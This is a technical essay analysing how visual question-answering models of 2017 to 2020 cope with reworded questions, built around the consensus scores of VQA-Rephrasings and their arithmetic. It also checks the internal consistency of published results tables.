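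CS(k + 1) = CS(k) × (c − k) / (n − k)

Since *c* can't exceed *n*, the last factor is at most 1. In the horse group, the factors are 2/3, 1/2 and 0, which take the score from 3/4 to 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The score stays level only if the model gets all the wordings right or the score is already zero. A model's average therefore falls if any group has both right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues found that every model's score dropped further as *k* increased, but some drop was inevitable for any model that wasn't perfectly stable, so only the size of the drop needs explaining.

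If wording never affected whether an answer was right, every group would be all right or all wrong, and CS(4) would equal CS(1), its highest possible value. If instead the model had the same probability *p* of answering any wording correctly, regardless of whether it got the others right, CS(4) would be *p*⁴ on average. For Pythia, whose CS(1) was 63.43%, CS(4) would be 63.4% in the first case and 16.2% in the second. Its actual CS(4) was 39.49%.

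A score well above *p*⁴ is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because questions differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that when repeated attempts by AI agents share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the simple power formula gives, and usually higher. The same reasoning applies to wordings. In the table, all three imaginary models answer 60% of wordings correctly.

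| Imaginary model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording never matters | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent successes; 90% chance on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 45% | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| Independent successes; 60% chance on every question | 60% | 36% | 21.6% | 13.0% |

The model in the middle row answers each wording independently of the others. Its CS(4) score is still two and a half times that of the model in the last row, but only because some questions are easy.

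CS(4) can also fall below *p*⁴. A model that gets exactly three of the four wordings right in every group has a CS(1) of 75% and a CS(4) of zero, whereas 0.75⁴ is about 32%. Something similar could happen if a model always failed on one style of rewording and most groups contained an example of it.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and the ratio CS(4)/CS(1)

Shah and colleagues considered it evident that a model with a higher consensus score at high values of *k* is more robust to wording. This holds for two models with the same CS(1), but otherwise the better score may simply reflect better accuracy. Suppose developers improve the part of a model that recognises objects and leave its question encoder alone. In 1,000 groups, the results might change like this:

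| | All four right | Two right | None right | CS(1) | CS(4) | CS(4)/CS(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 300 | 300 | 55% | 40% | 73% |
| After | 500 | 300 | 200 | 65% | 50% | 77% |

The model now recognises the relevant object in 100 groups that it used to get entirely wrong. CS(4) rises by ten percentage points, but the number of mixed groups, where rewording the question turns a right answer into a wrong one, is still 300.

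Dividing CS(4) by CS(1) removes part of this effect. The ratio is the probability that, for a right answer picked at random, the model also got the other three wordings of that question right. Pythia's ratio is 62%.

Other benchmarks, such as *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024), use the same idea. *DynaMath* has ten variants of each of 501 maths questions with images, made, for example, by changing the numbers or the graph. It divides the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all ten variants by the model's average accuracy. This ratio was close to 50% or lower for all 14 models tested. It isn't comparable with a ratio from VQA-Rephrasings, because ten variants give a model more chances to fail than four, and a new graph is a bigger change than a new wording.

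Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, divided an agent's rate of succeeding in all three attempts by its rate of succeeding once. When they translated the whole task into other languages, the ratio was highest for the weakest of their three agents, Qwen3-235B (0.63), and lowest for the strongest, Kimi-K2.5 (0.59). Qwen3-235B was therefore slightly more reliable than Kimi-K2.5 on the tasks it could solve.

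The ratio only partly solves the problem. In the example of the improved model, it still rose from 73% to 77% because the 100 newly solved groups were all stable. If successes were independent with the same probability *p*, the ratio would be *p*³, which is 22% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 51% for one that is right 80% of the time. The ratio also excludes groups in which the model gets nothing right, so four different wrong answers don't affect it. Changes between two accepted answers, such as "goose" and "bird", don't affect it either.

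### Pairs of questions and scores for agreement

Many tests have only one altered version of each question. The consensus score is then the share of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly, which is easier than getting four right. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get both right 36% of the time and all four right 13% of the time. This share of pairs also differs from CS(2) on VQA-Rephrasings, where half of the six pairs in each group consist of two rewordings without the original.

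Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, reported such a pair score next to a separate score for agreement. Their "comprehensive accuracy" is the share of pairs with two right answers, and their "self-consistency" is the share with two identical answers, right or wrong. In their rewording test, each pair has a single correct answer. For LXMERT, they found an accuracy of 67.8%, a self-consistency of 83.8% and a comprehensive accuracy of 61.9%. These three figures are enough to work out every possible outcome:

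| LXMERT's two answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same right answer | 61.9% |
| The same wrong answer | 21.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 11.8% |
| Two different wrong answers | 4.4% |

More than a fifth of the pairs had the same wrong answer to both wordings, which counts as a success for agreement and a failure for the consensus score. LXMERT changed its answer in 16.2% of pairs, and in about a quarter of those both answers were wrong, so a score based only on correctness would miss the change. Jimenez and colleagues also tested people, whose self-consistency on rewordings was 96.6%.

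Later work has often scored agreement and correctness separately. *MM-R3* (2024) measured both on reworded questions and found that Qwen-VL-Chat was less accurate than GPT-4V but more consistent. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), models chose the same answer to a reworded text question and to a version with a picture 62.53% of the time on average, but got both right only 42.19% of the time. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) combined the two kinds of score in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A model with 30% accuracy and 90% consistency would get 45%, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give.

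Pure agreement scores are also calculated in different ways. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about X-rays, counts a question as flipped if any rewording gets a different answer from the original. The share of flipped questions rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording had a 10% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, three rewordings would flip 27% of questions and ten would flip 65%. *PSF-Med* therefore also reports the share of individual rewordings whose answer differs from the original's. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four rewordings, one of which changes the answer. That question contributes 100% to the first rate and 25% to the second.

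*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of language models, includes a milder measure, the mismatch rate. It compares the answer to the original question with the most common answer to the rewordings. The horse group, with "yes" to the original, "yes" to two rewordings and "no" to the third, shows how far these measures can diverge:

| Measure | Result for the horse group |
|---|---|
| CS(4) | 0, complete failure |
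| CS(2) | 1/2 |
| Flip if any rewording disagrees | 1, a flip |
| Share of rewordings that disagree with the original | 1/3 |
| Mismatch with the majority of rewordings | 0, no mismatch |

Agreement is most informative when a question has only two possible answers, because any changed answer then goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even so, a model can be fairly accurate but very unstable. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model that answered 78.7% of one set of X-ray questions correctly but changed 74% of its predictions when the questions were reworded.

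### Free-form answers

Both VQA accuracy and the consensus score depend on exact matches with short human answers. This suited the models of 2018, whose fixed answer lists came from the annotators' vocabulary. Models that write their answers freely often give a correct answer in words no annotator used.

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) measured how often this happens, using human judgments of about 22,100 answers by several models. In 16.33% of cases, at least four out of five people considered the answer correct, but its VQA accuracy was below 0.5, which means it matched at most one human answer. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.72% of cases.

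They then sorted 400 of the undervalued answers by cause, with some answers in more than one category. The most common causes were questions with several reasonable answers (34.25%), answers with more or less detail than the human ones (27.75%) and synonyms (21%). When asked what country's flag a picture showed, one model answered "american". The annotators had written "usa" and "united states of america", so the model got no credit.

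The consensus score is slightly more forgiving, because an answer that matches one person still counts in full. But an answer like "american" fails on both scores, and CS(4) makes the effect larger because it requires all four answers to be right. A model that is always right in substance but has a 10% chance on each wording of using a phrase that no annotator wrote would have a CS(4) of only 66%, if these mismatches were independent. A model that answered "usa" to one wording and "american" to another would even seem to have given two different answers.

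One workaround is to make models answer in the annotators' style. Mañas and colleagues objected that a flaw in the scoring method shouldn't determine how people build models. They instead had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 3, given the question and the human answers. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human judgments, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. But for one version of the older model BLIP on VQA v2 questions, exact matching did slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.84.

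A consensus score could use such ratings instead of exact matches without changing the rest of the formula. Researchers would have to decide whether the middle rating counts as correct. The grader would also need to be very reliable, because wrongly rejecting one answer would lower a group's CS(4) from 1 to 0.

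## What the leading models of 2018 lost

Shah and colleagues tested four VQA models from 2017 and 2018. The models follow the common design of the time but differ in how they process the question and the image. The last column shows the accuracy Shah and colleagues reported for each model on VQA v2 test questions.

| Model | Question | Image | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | One vector, from an encoder first trained on whole sentences | Grid of 14 × 14 squares | 63.20% |
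| Bottom-Up Top-Down (BUTD) | One vector, built up from word vectors | Detected objects | 66.25% |
| Pythia | As BUTD, with a learned weight for each word | Detected objects, from a newer detector | 68.43% |
| BAN | A separate vector for each word position | Detected objects, weighted separately for each word | 69.64% |

BUTD, by Anderson and colleagues, won the 2017 challenge, and Pythia is its successor. Shah and colleagues tested a single Pythia model, not the combination of 30 networks that won in 2018.

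BAN (bilinear attention networks) computes an attention weight for every pair of a question word and an image region, instead of compressing the question into one vector before applying attention to the image. With 14 words and 100 regions, it computes 1,400 weights. Kim, Jun and Zhang (2018), in *Bilinear Attention Networks*, reasoned that a question may mention several things, and that a single set of attention weights has to cover all of them. Using pairwise weights instead of a single set raised accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set from 64.59% to 65.36%.

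*MUTAN* (Ben-younes, Cadene and colleagues, 2017), the oldest of the four models, focused on a richer way of combining the question vector with the image vector. Its question encoder started from the one in *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015), which was trained on books to reconstruct the sentences around a given sentence, and so gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meaning and syntax. The other three models start from vectors for single words, so MUTAN might seem the best prepared for rewordings.

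Shah and colleagues used the public code for each model and trained it on the VQA v2 training set alone, never on the rewordings.

### Accuracy on originals and rewordings

The table gives the published results in percent. "CC" marks models trained with cycle consistency, the paper's own method. The last two columns, the drop and the ratio, are calculated from the published figures. The drop is VQA accuracy on the originals (ORI) minus VQA accuracy on the rewordings (REP), in percentage points. Some of the published consensus scores are inconsistent with one another.

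| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | ORI | REP | Drop | CS(4)/CS(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 | 59.08 | 46.87 | 12.2 | 0.58 |
| BUTD | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 | 61.51 | 51.22 | 10.3 | 0.57 |
| BUTD + CC | 61.66 | 50.79 | 44.68 | 42.55 | 62.44 | 52.58 | 9.9 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 | 64.08 | 54.20 | 9.9 | 0.62 |
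| Pythia + CC | 64.36 | 55.45 | 50.92 | 44.30 | 64.52 | 55.65 | 8.9 | 0.69 |
| BAN | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 | 64.97 | 55.87 | 9.1 | 0.61 |
| BAN + CC | 65.77 | 56.94 | 51.76 | 48.18 | 65.87 | 56.59 | 9.3 | 0.73 |

With ordinary training, the models lost between 9.1 and 12.2 percentage points of accuracy when people reworded the questions. MUTAN lost about a fifth of its accuracy on the originals, and BAN lost about a seventh. These losses were larger than the differences between the models. BAN, the most accurate of the four, did worse on the rewordings (55.87%) than MUTAN did on the originals (59.08%).

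The more accurate models lost less accuracy on the reworded questions. MUTAN had the largest drop, followed by BUTD, Pythia and BAN. Rewordings that changed a question's meaning may account for part of every drop, but they probably do not explain this order, because all four models answered the same questions.

MUTAN lost the most despite its sentence encoder. But it also uses coarser image features and a shorter list of answers than BUTD or BAN, so its loss doesn't show that sentence encoders are useless against rewording. Whether the encoder gives two questions similar vectors also depends partly on their syntax, which many of the rewordings change.

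The models differ less clearly in their CS(4)/CS(1) ratios, which lie between 57% and 62%. BAN was slightly more accurate than Pythia but slightly less stable by this measure.

The original questions are a random sample of the validation set, so a model should score about as well on them as on the whole set. BAN's scores were about a point apart, at 64.97% on the sample and 66.04% on the whole set. BUTD scored 61.51% on the sample and 65.05% on the whole set, a gap far too large to be chance in a sample of 40,504 questions. Shah and colleagues don't comment on it. The two figures might come from different training runs, but the comparison between originals and rewordings would still be sound if the scores for both came from the same run.

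Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, retrained BUTD, Pythia and BAN and looked only at rewordings of questions whose original wording the model had answered correctly. BUTD answered 79.21% of these rewordings correctly, Pythia 79.31% and BAN 79.93%. All three models therefore got about one in five of these rewordings wrong. In one example, Pythia correctly answered "1" to "How many sailboats are there?" but answered "2" to all three rewordings, including "How many sailboats do you see?"

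Recent models typically lose less than this. *OpenView* (2025) used a language model to reword the questions in its own benchmark, and GPT-5's overall score only moved from 59.74% to 59.57%. Machine rewordings may be easier than human ones, however, and some recent models are still sensitive to phrasing. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, three open models were consistent across all eight phrasings of a colour question in 81.7% of cases on average.

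### Why Pythia did not fall from 64% to 39%

Pythia's row lists a VQA accuracy of 64.08% on the original questions and a CS(4) of 39.49%. These are different measures, so they don't show that rewording cut the model's performance from 64% to 39%. Shah and colleagues suggest such a drop in their preprint, where they write that Pythia's performance "is reduced to" a consensus score of 39.49%. In the published version, they write that Pythia "has" that score.

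The first figure is an average over single questions, and the second is the share of groups with four right answers. A model could show a large gap between the two even if it were equally accurate on originals and rewordings, because getting four answers right is harder than getting one.

Pythia's VQA accuracy fell from 64.08% on the originals to 54.20% on the rewordings, a loss of 9.9 points, which shows how much harder the rewordings were on average. Its consensus score fell from 63.43% for single wordings, CS(1), to 39.49% for all four, CS(4), which shows how often a success on one wording extended to the whole group. Both comparisons are fair, whereas comparing accuracy on the originals with CS(4) is misleading. That comparison gives a fall similar to the one in consensus score only because Pythia's CS(1) happens to be close to its accuracy on the originals.

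### What cycle consistency changed

Shah and colleagues also proposed a way to make the models more stable. During training, a second network takes the VQA model's answer and the photograph and generates a question that the answer would fit. The VQA model then answers the generated question, and the training penalises it if this answer differs from the correct answer to the original question. A filter keeps only generated questions that the VQA model answers correctly or whose encoding is very close to that of the original question.

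Without the filter, BUTD's accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set fell from 65.05% to 60.84%, because many of the generated questions were not valid rewordings. Accuracy rose to 65.53% with the filter.

On the collection itself, the method improved the strictest consensus score far more than accuracy. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Model | CS(1) | CS(3) | CS(4) | ORI | REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
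| BUTD | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia | 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| BAN | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With cycle consistency, BAN's CS(4) rose from 39.87% to 48.18%, while its accuracy on the rewordings rose by only 0.7 points. Its accuracy on the original questions rose slightly more, so the drop from originals to rewordings grew from 9.1 to 9.3 points. Measured by this drop alone, cycle consistency would appear not to have improved BAN's robustness.

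Both results are possible because CS(4) depends on how right answers are distributed across groups. Per 1,000 groups, BAN with cycle consistency gave only about 36 more right answers out of 4,000 but got about 83 more groups entirely right. Most of the improvement in CS(4) therefore came from concentrating right answers in the same groups, so some other groups had fewer than before.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. BUTD and BAN gained about twice as much on CS(4) as on CS(3), while Pythia gained about the same on both. Shah and colleagues don't explain this difference or report repeated training runs. Kim and colleagues found that BAN's validation accuracy typically varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, but nobody has published a similar figure for its consensus score.

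The question generator normally receives the image regions that the VQA model weighted most heavily when answering the original question. When Shah and colleagues gave it image features without these weights, Pythia's CS(4) gain was 3.58 points. In the text, they compare this with a gain of 8.08 points for the full method, but their table lists 8.08 as BUTD's gain and 4.81 as Pythia's. If the table is right, the weights added about 1.2 points.

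The generated questions may also be of little use as ordinary training data. Kant and colleagues later used the same question generator to make extra training questions for a newer model. Adding them barely changed the model's CS(4), from 51.82% to 51.85%, and lowered its accuracy on the validation set from 66.46% to 64.50%. They judged these questions worse than those they made by back-translation, and the generator produced only about one usable rewording per question, compared with nearly three from back-translation. The newer model was already more stable than Pythia and BAN, so the same questions might have helped those models more.

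### Did the models look in the wrong place?

Shah and colleagues suggested that attention was part of the problem. When the wording changed, a model might give weight to different regions of the photograph and miss the object in question. In their main example, the correct answer to all four wordings is "yellow". Pythia answered "yellow" to two and "blue" to the other two, and the attention maps show that it failed to focus on the relevant part of the image for some wordings. The version trained with cycle consistency focused on the relevant regions and answered "yellow" for all four.

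The supplement by Shah and colleagues has five more examples, each with two wordings. In four of them, ordinary Pythia got only one wording right, for instance by changing its answer from "taking off" to "landing", while the cycle-consistent version got both right. The fifth is a counting question with the answer 4. Ordinary Pythia answered "2" both times, while the cycle-consistent version changed its answer from "6" to "2".

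These examples illustrate the explanation but can't show how often it applies, because Shah and colleagues selected them. Even in these cases, the maps don't prove that attention caused the wrong answer, because the question vector also affects the answer after the attention step.

Goel and colleagues measured the shift over many questions by calculating the average distance between a model's attention weights for an original question and for its rewordings. They did this before and after applying their own training method, in which the model also had to answer yes-or-no questions implied by its first answer, such as "Is there 1 sailboat?"

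| Model | Attention shift, ordinary training (× 10⁻⁴) | Attention shift, new training (× 10⁻⁴) | Rewordings right, ordinary training | Rewordings right, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 15.51 | 13.88 | 79.21% | 80.77% |
| BAN | 5.03 | 3.64 | 79.93% | 81.62% |
| Pythia | 5.40 | 3.37 | 79.31% | 82.40% |

The last two columns again count only groups whose original question the model answered correctly. After the new training, each model's attention shifted less and it answered more of the rewordings correctly, as the explanation would predict. But the training could have caused both changes separately. The pattern is much weaker across models. Under ordinary training, BUTD's attention shifted almost three times as far as Pythia's, yet the two answered the rewordings equally well. This comparison is rough because the models arrange their attention weights differently.

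The shifts also look very small. BUTD's average shift was 0.0016, while two sets of positive weights that each add up to 1 can be up to 1.41 apart. Goel and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the distances. If they didn't, attention hardly moved for most rewordings, and large shifts like those in the printed examples must have been rare.

Shah and colleagues tried to reduce the shifts in attention that they thought caused the errors. They added a penalty to Pythia's cycle-consistent training that grew with the distance between its attention weights for the original question and for the generated one. The penalty lowered accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set by 1.34 points, whereas cycle consistency had raised it by 0.25. If shifting attention were the main cause of the errors, the penalty should have helped.

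Shah and colleagues suspected that training had become too difficult because it had to minimise many penalties at once. The generated questions may also have contributed, since forcing equal attention makes sense only if the two questions mean the same thing. The researchers left the penalty out of their final method and gave no consensus score for the model trained with it, so the penalty may have made Pythia's answers more stable but less accurate.

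## How many answers flipped: what the consensus scores reveal

An answer flip is a change in the model's answer when only the wording of the question changes. Shah and colleagues didn't report how often this happened. They could have counted flips easily, because their models pick each answer from a fixed list and a script could check whether the answers to the four wordings were identical. The published scores measure only whether answers were right, but they still set a minimum on the number of groups with a flip. A complete and consistent set of consensus scores also gives the exact number of groups with one, two, three or four right answers. None of the papers contains these figures, but readers can calculate them from the published scores with simple arithmetic.

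### Why the drop in accuracy is not a flip rate

Pythia's accuracy was 9.9 points lower on the rewordings than on the originals. This drop is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure how many answers changed. Kant and colleagues, for example, print one group in which their baseline model got the original question wrong but some of the rewordings right.

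*Same Question, Different Answers* reports the two directions separately for language models. Suppose that *a* is a model's accuracy on the originals, *L* is the share of right answers that become wrong after rewording, and *G* is the share of wrong answers that become right. If every answer is simply right or wrong, then

drop = a × L − (1 − a) × G

For Pythia, we can estimate both parts. Goel and colleagues found that it got 79.31% of the rewordings right when it had answered the original correctly, so *L* was about 21%. With an accuracy of 64% on the originals, about 13 of every 100 rewordings turned a right answer into a wrong one. The net drop was only about 10, so about 3 must have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Rewording therefore changed whether the answer was right in about 17 cases out of 100. The estimate is rough because Goel and colleagues retrained the model and because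 VQA accuracy gives partial credit.

A flip from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020) counted flips directly and found that BUTD changed 36.72% of its answers on machine-made paraphrases, while its accuracy fell by only about nine points.

### The minimum share of mixed groups

The consensus score gives a firmer figure for how often answers flipped. If a model gets some of a question's four wordings right and others wrong, its answer must have changed, because all four are scored against the same ten human answers.

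The difference between CS(1) and CS(4) comes entirely from mixed groups. A group with four right answers adds the same amount to both scores, and a group with none adds nothing to either. A mixed group adds nothing to CS(4), but it adds 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 to CS(1), depending on how many of its answers are right. Since no mixed group can add more than 3/4,

share of mixed groups ≥ 4/3 × (CS(1) − CS(4))

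Pythia scored 63.43% on CS(1) and 39.49% on CS(4), a difference of 23.94 points. At least 31.9% of its groups, or about 12,900 of the 40,504, were therefore mixed. The minimum is 32% for MUTAN, 33% for BAN and 35% for BUTD, but only 23% for BAN with cycle consistency.

The real share equals the minimum only if every mixed group has exactly three right answers. Groups with one or two right answers contribute less to the difference, so it takes more of them to produce the same difference.

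### Recovering the number of right answers per group

Together, the four consensus scores determine the share of groups with each number of right answers. Only groups with four right answers count towards CS(4), so CS(4) is their share. CS(3) also includes a quarter of a point for each group with three right answers, so the share of those groups is four times the difference between CS(3) and CS(4). The same reasoning gives the share with two right answers from CS(2) and the share with one from CS(1), and the remaining groups have none.

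In 2020, Kant and colleagues published all four scores for a transformer, a newer type of model. With ordinary training, it scored 67.58%, 60.04%, 55.53% and 52.36% for *k* from 1 to 4. A second version, also trained to represent rewordings of a question in similar ways (contrastive training), scored 68.62%, 61.42%, 57.08% and 53.99%.

| Right answers in the group | Formula | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
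|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | CS(4) | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 4 × (CS(3) − CS(4)) | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 6 × (CS(2) − 2 CS(3) + CS(4)) | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 4 × (CS(1) − 3 CS(2) + 3 CS(3) − CS(4)) | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 0 | The remainder | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| **1 to 3 (mixed)** | Sum of the three middle rows | **27.5%** | **26.3%** |

With ordinary training, the transformer had mixed results in 27.5% of groups, or about 11,100. CS(1) and CS(4) alone give a minimum of 20.3%, which misses about a quarter of the mixed groups. When the model answered at least one wording of a question correctly, it failed on another wording about a third of the time.

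The distribution can also change how two models compare. Training for the contrastive version above alternated between two objectives, and Kant and colleagues also tried a version that combined both at every step. Rewording a question was less likely to change whether the combined version was right, even though its slightly lower CS(4), 53.63%, would suggest that it was less robust. Only 25.4% of its groups were mixed, compared with 26.3% for the alternating version. Its CS(4) was lower because it got no wording right in 21.0% of groups, compared with 19.7%.

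CS(1) and CS(2) also show how often two wordings of a question lead to different results. CS(1) is the chance that the model answers a randomly chosen wording correctly, and CS(2) is the chance that it answers two correctly. The difference is the chance that the first is right and the second wrong. Counting both orders, the chance that exactly one of the two is right is

2 × (CS(1) − CS(2))

This figure is 15.1% for the transformer with ordinary training. It resembles a measure in *PSF-Med*, the share of all paraphrase pairs that got different answers, except that *PSF-Med* compares the answers themselves. On a sample of 500 questions, that measure ranked the medical models in the same order as the share of questions with at least one flip, and the two measures correlated at 0.94.

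### Scores in the 2019 table that do not fit together

The same formulas give impossible results for four of the seven rows that Shah and colleagues published. For example, Pythia's scores imply that −2.2% of its groups had exactly two right answers.

Pythia's score falls by 6.09 points from CS(2) to CS(3) and by 6.45 from CS(3) to CS(4), but the second drop cannot be larger than the first. A group with three right answers scores 1/2 on CS(2), 1/4 on CS(3) and 0 on CS(4), so its score falls by 1/4 at each step. The score of a group with two right answers falls by 1/6 at the first step and doesn't change at the second. All other groups' scores stay the same, so the average must fall at least as much at the first step as at the second.

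| Model | Fall from CS(2) to CS(3) | Fall from CS(3) to CS(4) | Implied share of groups with two right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 4.69 | 6.18 | −8.9% |
| BUTD | 6.42 | 6.07 | 2.1% |
| BUTD + CC | 6.11 | 2.13 | 23.9% |
| Pythia | 6.09 | 6.45 | −2.2% |
| Pythia + CC | 4.53 | 6.62 | −12.5% |
| BAN | 5.63 | 7.58 | −11.7% |
| BAN + CC | 5.18 | 3.58 | 9.6% |

Rounding can't explain the negative values. The published scores have two decimal places, so rounding can shift the last column by at most 0.12 percentage points. So in each of the four rows, the scores for *k* = 2, 3 and 4 can't all have been computed with the published formula on the same groups.

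The other three rows are possible but not necessarily right. According to BUTD's scores, 27% of its groups had one right answer, 2% had two and 24% had three. With cycle consistency, these shares would be 3%, 24% and 9%. A jump from 2% to 24% in groups with two right answers would be strange, and the transformer's distribution is much smoother, so the exact splits for BUTD are hard to trust.

Most later scores give possible distributions, including all eleven sets in the appendix by Kant and colleagues. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022) tested nine pretrained models on the collection, each with ordinary training and with a new training method. Four of the resulting 18 sets of scores are impossible. In one of them, mPLUG's score falls by 3.63 points from CS(1) to CS(2) and then by 5.12 from CS(2) to CS(3), which would require a negative number of groups with one right answer. Inconsistent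 scores therefore also occur outside the 2019 paper, though they are unusually common there.

### What the inconsistency means for the minimum

The minimum shares of mixed groups depend only on CS(1) and CS(4), so errors in CS(2) and CS(3) don't affect them. But CS(4) could be wrong in the four inconsistent rows.

The share of mixed groups can also be estimated without CS(4). From CS(1) to CS(2), a mixed group's score falls by 1/4 of a point if it has one or three right answers, and by 1/3 if it has two. The share of mixed groups must therefore be between three and four times the overall fall from CS(1) to CS(2). For the transformer with ordinary training, that range is 22.6% to 30.2%, which includes the exact figure of 27.5%.

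| Model | Minimum from CS(1) and CS(4) | Range from CS(1) and CS(2) |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 31.9% | 39.2–52.2% |
| BUTD | 34.8% | 40.8–54.4% |
| BUTD + CC | 25.5% | 32.6–43.5% |
| Pythia | 31.9% | 34.2–45.6% |
| Pythia + CC | 26.7% | 26.7–35.6% |
| BAN | 33.3% | 35.4–47.2% |
| BAN + CC | 23.5% | 26.5–35.3% |

The negative shares don't depend on CS(1), so if an inconsistent row contains only one wrong score, that score must be CS(2), CS(3) or CS(4). At least one of the two calculations doesn't use it. The second calculation never gives a lower minimum than the first, except for Pythia with cycle consistency, where the difference is 0.02 points. The minimum shares would therefore still hold if only one score were wrong. If several scores in the same row are wrong, or if they follow some other formula, neither calculation is reliable.

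The four ordinary models of 2017 and 2018 therefore probably changed between right and wrong answers in about a third of the groups or more. If CS(1) and CS(2) are right, BAN had fewer mixed groups with cycle consistency than without it, because the two ranges don't quite overlap. For BUTD and Pythia the ranges do overlap, so we can't tell from these two scores alone whether the method reduced the number of mixed groups.

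The models' individual answers would resolve the question, because anyone could then count the right answers in each group. The scoring code might also help. The dataset page by Shah and colleagues refers readers to a "VQA-Eval repository" for it, but no public copy seems to be available. The page has no correction notice, and the conference version of the paper has the same scores as the preprint.

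### The gain of 8.08 points

Shah and colleagues write in both versions of their paper that cycle consistency raised Pythia's CS(4) by 8.08 points, but their table shows a gain of 4.81 for Pythia and 8.08 for BUTD. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* reprints the scores and lists gains that match the table.

The same passage mentions a gain of 0.5 points in VQA accuracy, but this doesn't show which model the figures belong to, because both gained about that much. BUTD gained 0.48 points on the VQA v2 validation set, and Pythia gained 0.45 on the test questions.

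Pythia's two published CS(4) scores differ by 4.81 points, not 8.08. If the gain were 8.08 points, its CS(4) with cycle consistency would be 47.57%, and that row of the table would pass the consistency check. The rows for ordinary Pythia, MUTAN and BAN would still fail.

### Flips that the scores cannot show

A group can contain flips without being mixed, because a model can change from one wrong answer to another. On the counting question in the supplement by Shah and colleagues, Pythia with cycle consistency changed its answer from "6" to "2". Both answers were wrong, so the change didn't affect its consensus score. The transformer with ordinary training had no right answers in 20.2% of groups. If all of these contained a flip, the share of groups with flips would rise from 27.5% to 47.6%.

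The consensus scores also don't show changes between accepted answers, such as from "goose" to "bird". These can occur even in the 52.4% of groups where the transformer got every answer right, if people gave more than one answer to the original question.

The share of mixed groups also counts a group in which the model fails only on the original question the same as one in which it fails only on a rewording. Separate accuracy figures for originals and rewordings show which kind of failure is more common overall, but not which occurred in a particular group.

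Researchers have to compare the answers directly to find all the flips. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports the share of question sets in which a language model gives at least two different answers, whether or not any of them is right. Direct counts can also leave out some responses when models write freely. *PSF-Med*, which counts changes between "yes" and "no", excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, mostly because the models hedged, refused to answer or went off topic.

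Even a direct count wouldn't show how many flips were mistakes, because some rewordings change the meaning of the question and so justify a different answer. Nobody has measured how many rewordings do this.

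## Models of 2020: pretrained language encoders and training on paraphrases

Most of the leading models of 2018 used word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, but the part that combined them into a question vector was trained from scratch on VQA v2. That part therefore learned only from the phrasings that the dataset's question writers used. In 2020, some researchers used question encoders pretrained on much more text, while others added paraphrases to the training data.

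### Replacing the question encoder

Jolly and Kapoor replaced BUTD's question encoder, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), with SBERT. SBERT is a version of BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, with further training to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. SBERT turns a question into 768 numbers, which a small learned layer reduces to 512 before BUTD combines them with the image.

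With SBERT, accuracy on the rewordings (REP) rose from 54.27% to 57.21%, while accuracy on the originals (ORI) fell from 63.13% to 62.50%. The gap shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3, mostly because the model answered the rewordings better.

Jolly and Kapoor say the small loss on the original questions arose because the GRU had trained on VQA v2 questions and SBERT had not. Replacing the GRU with SBERT brought in knowledge of language from outside VQA v2, and it also kept the question encoder from learning the habits of VQA v2's question writers. Either effect could help with unfamiliar wordings.

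A second experiment helps to separate them. LXMERT is a transformer, a type of network in which each word or image region can draw on information from all the others. Jolly and Kapoor trained one version that started from random weights, one whose language part started from BERT's weights, and one that started from the weights of LXMERT's own pretraining on images paired with text. Each cell in the table gives VQA accuracy in percent, first on the original questions and then on the rewordings.

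| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 81.27 → 75.73 | 41.53 → 33.08 | 54.98 → 43.52 | 63.13 → 54.27 | 8.86 |
| BUTD with SBERT | 81.46 → 77.46 | 40.22 → 35.91 | 53.91 → 47.40 | 62.50 → 57.21 | 5.29 |
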